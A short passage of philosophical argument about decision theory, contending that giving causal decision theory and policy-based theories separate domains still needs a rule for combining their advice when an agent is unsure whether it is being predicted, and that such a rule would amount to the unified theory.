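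Someone who prefers partial theories might try to avoid all this by giving each theory its own domain, with CDT for agents whom nobody predicts and a theory of policies for programs that others can read. This works if the agent knows which case it is in. An agent that isn't sure whether anyone is predicting it has to combine the two theories' advice. A rule for combining advice that worked for every agent and every set of theories would cover all decision problems. Anyone who could justify such a rule without appealing to a further rule would have a large part of the unified theory that the partial theories were supposed to replace.
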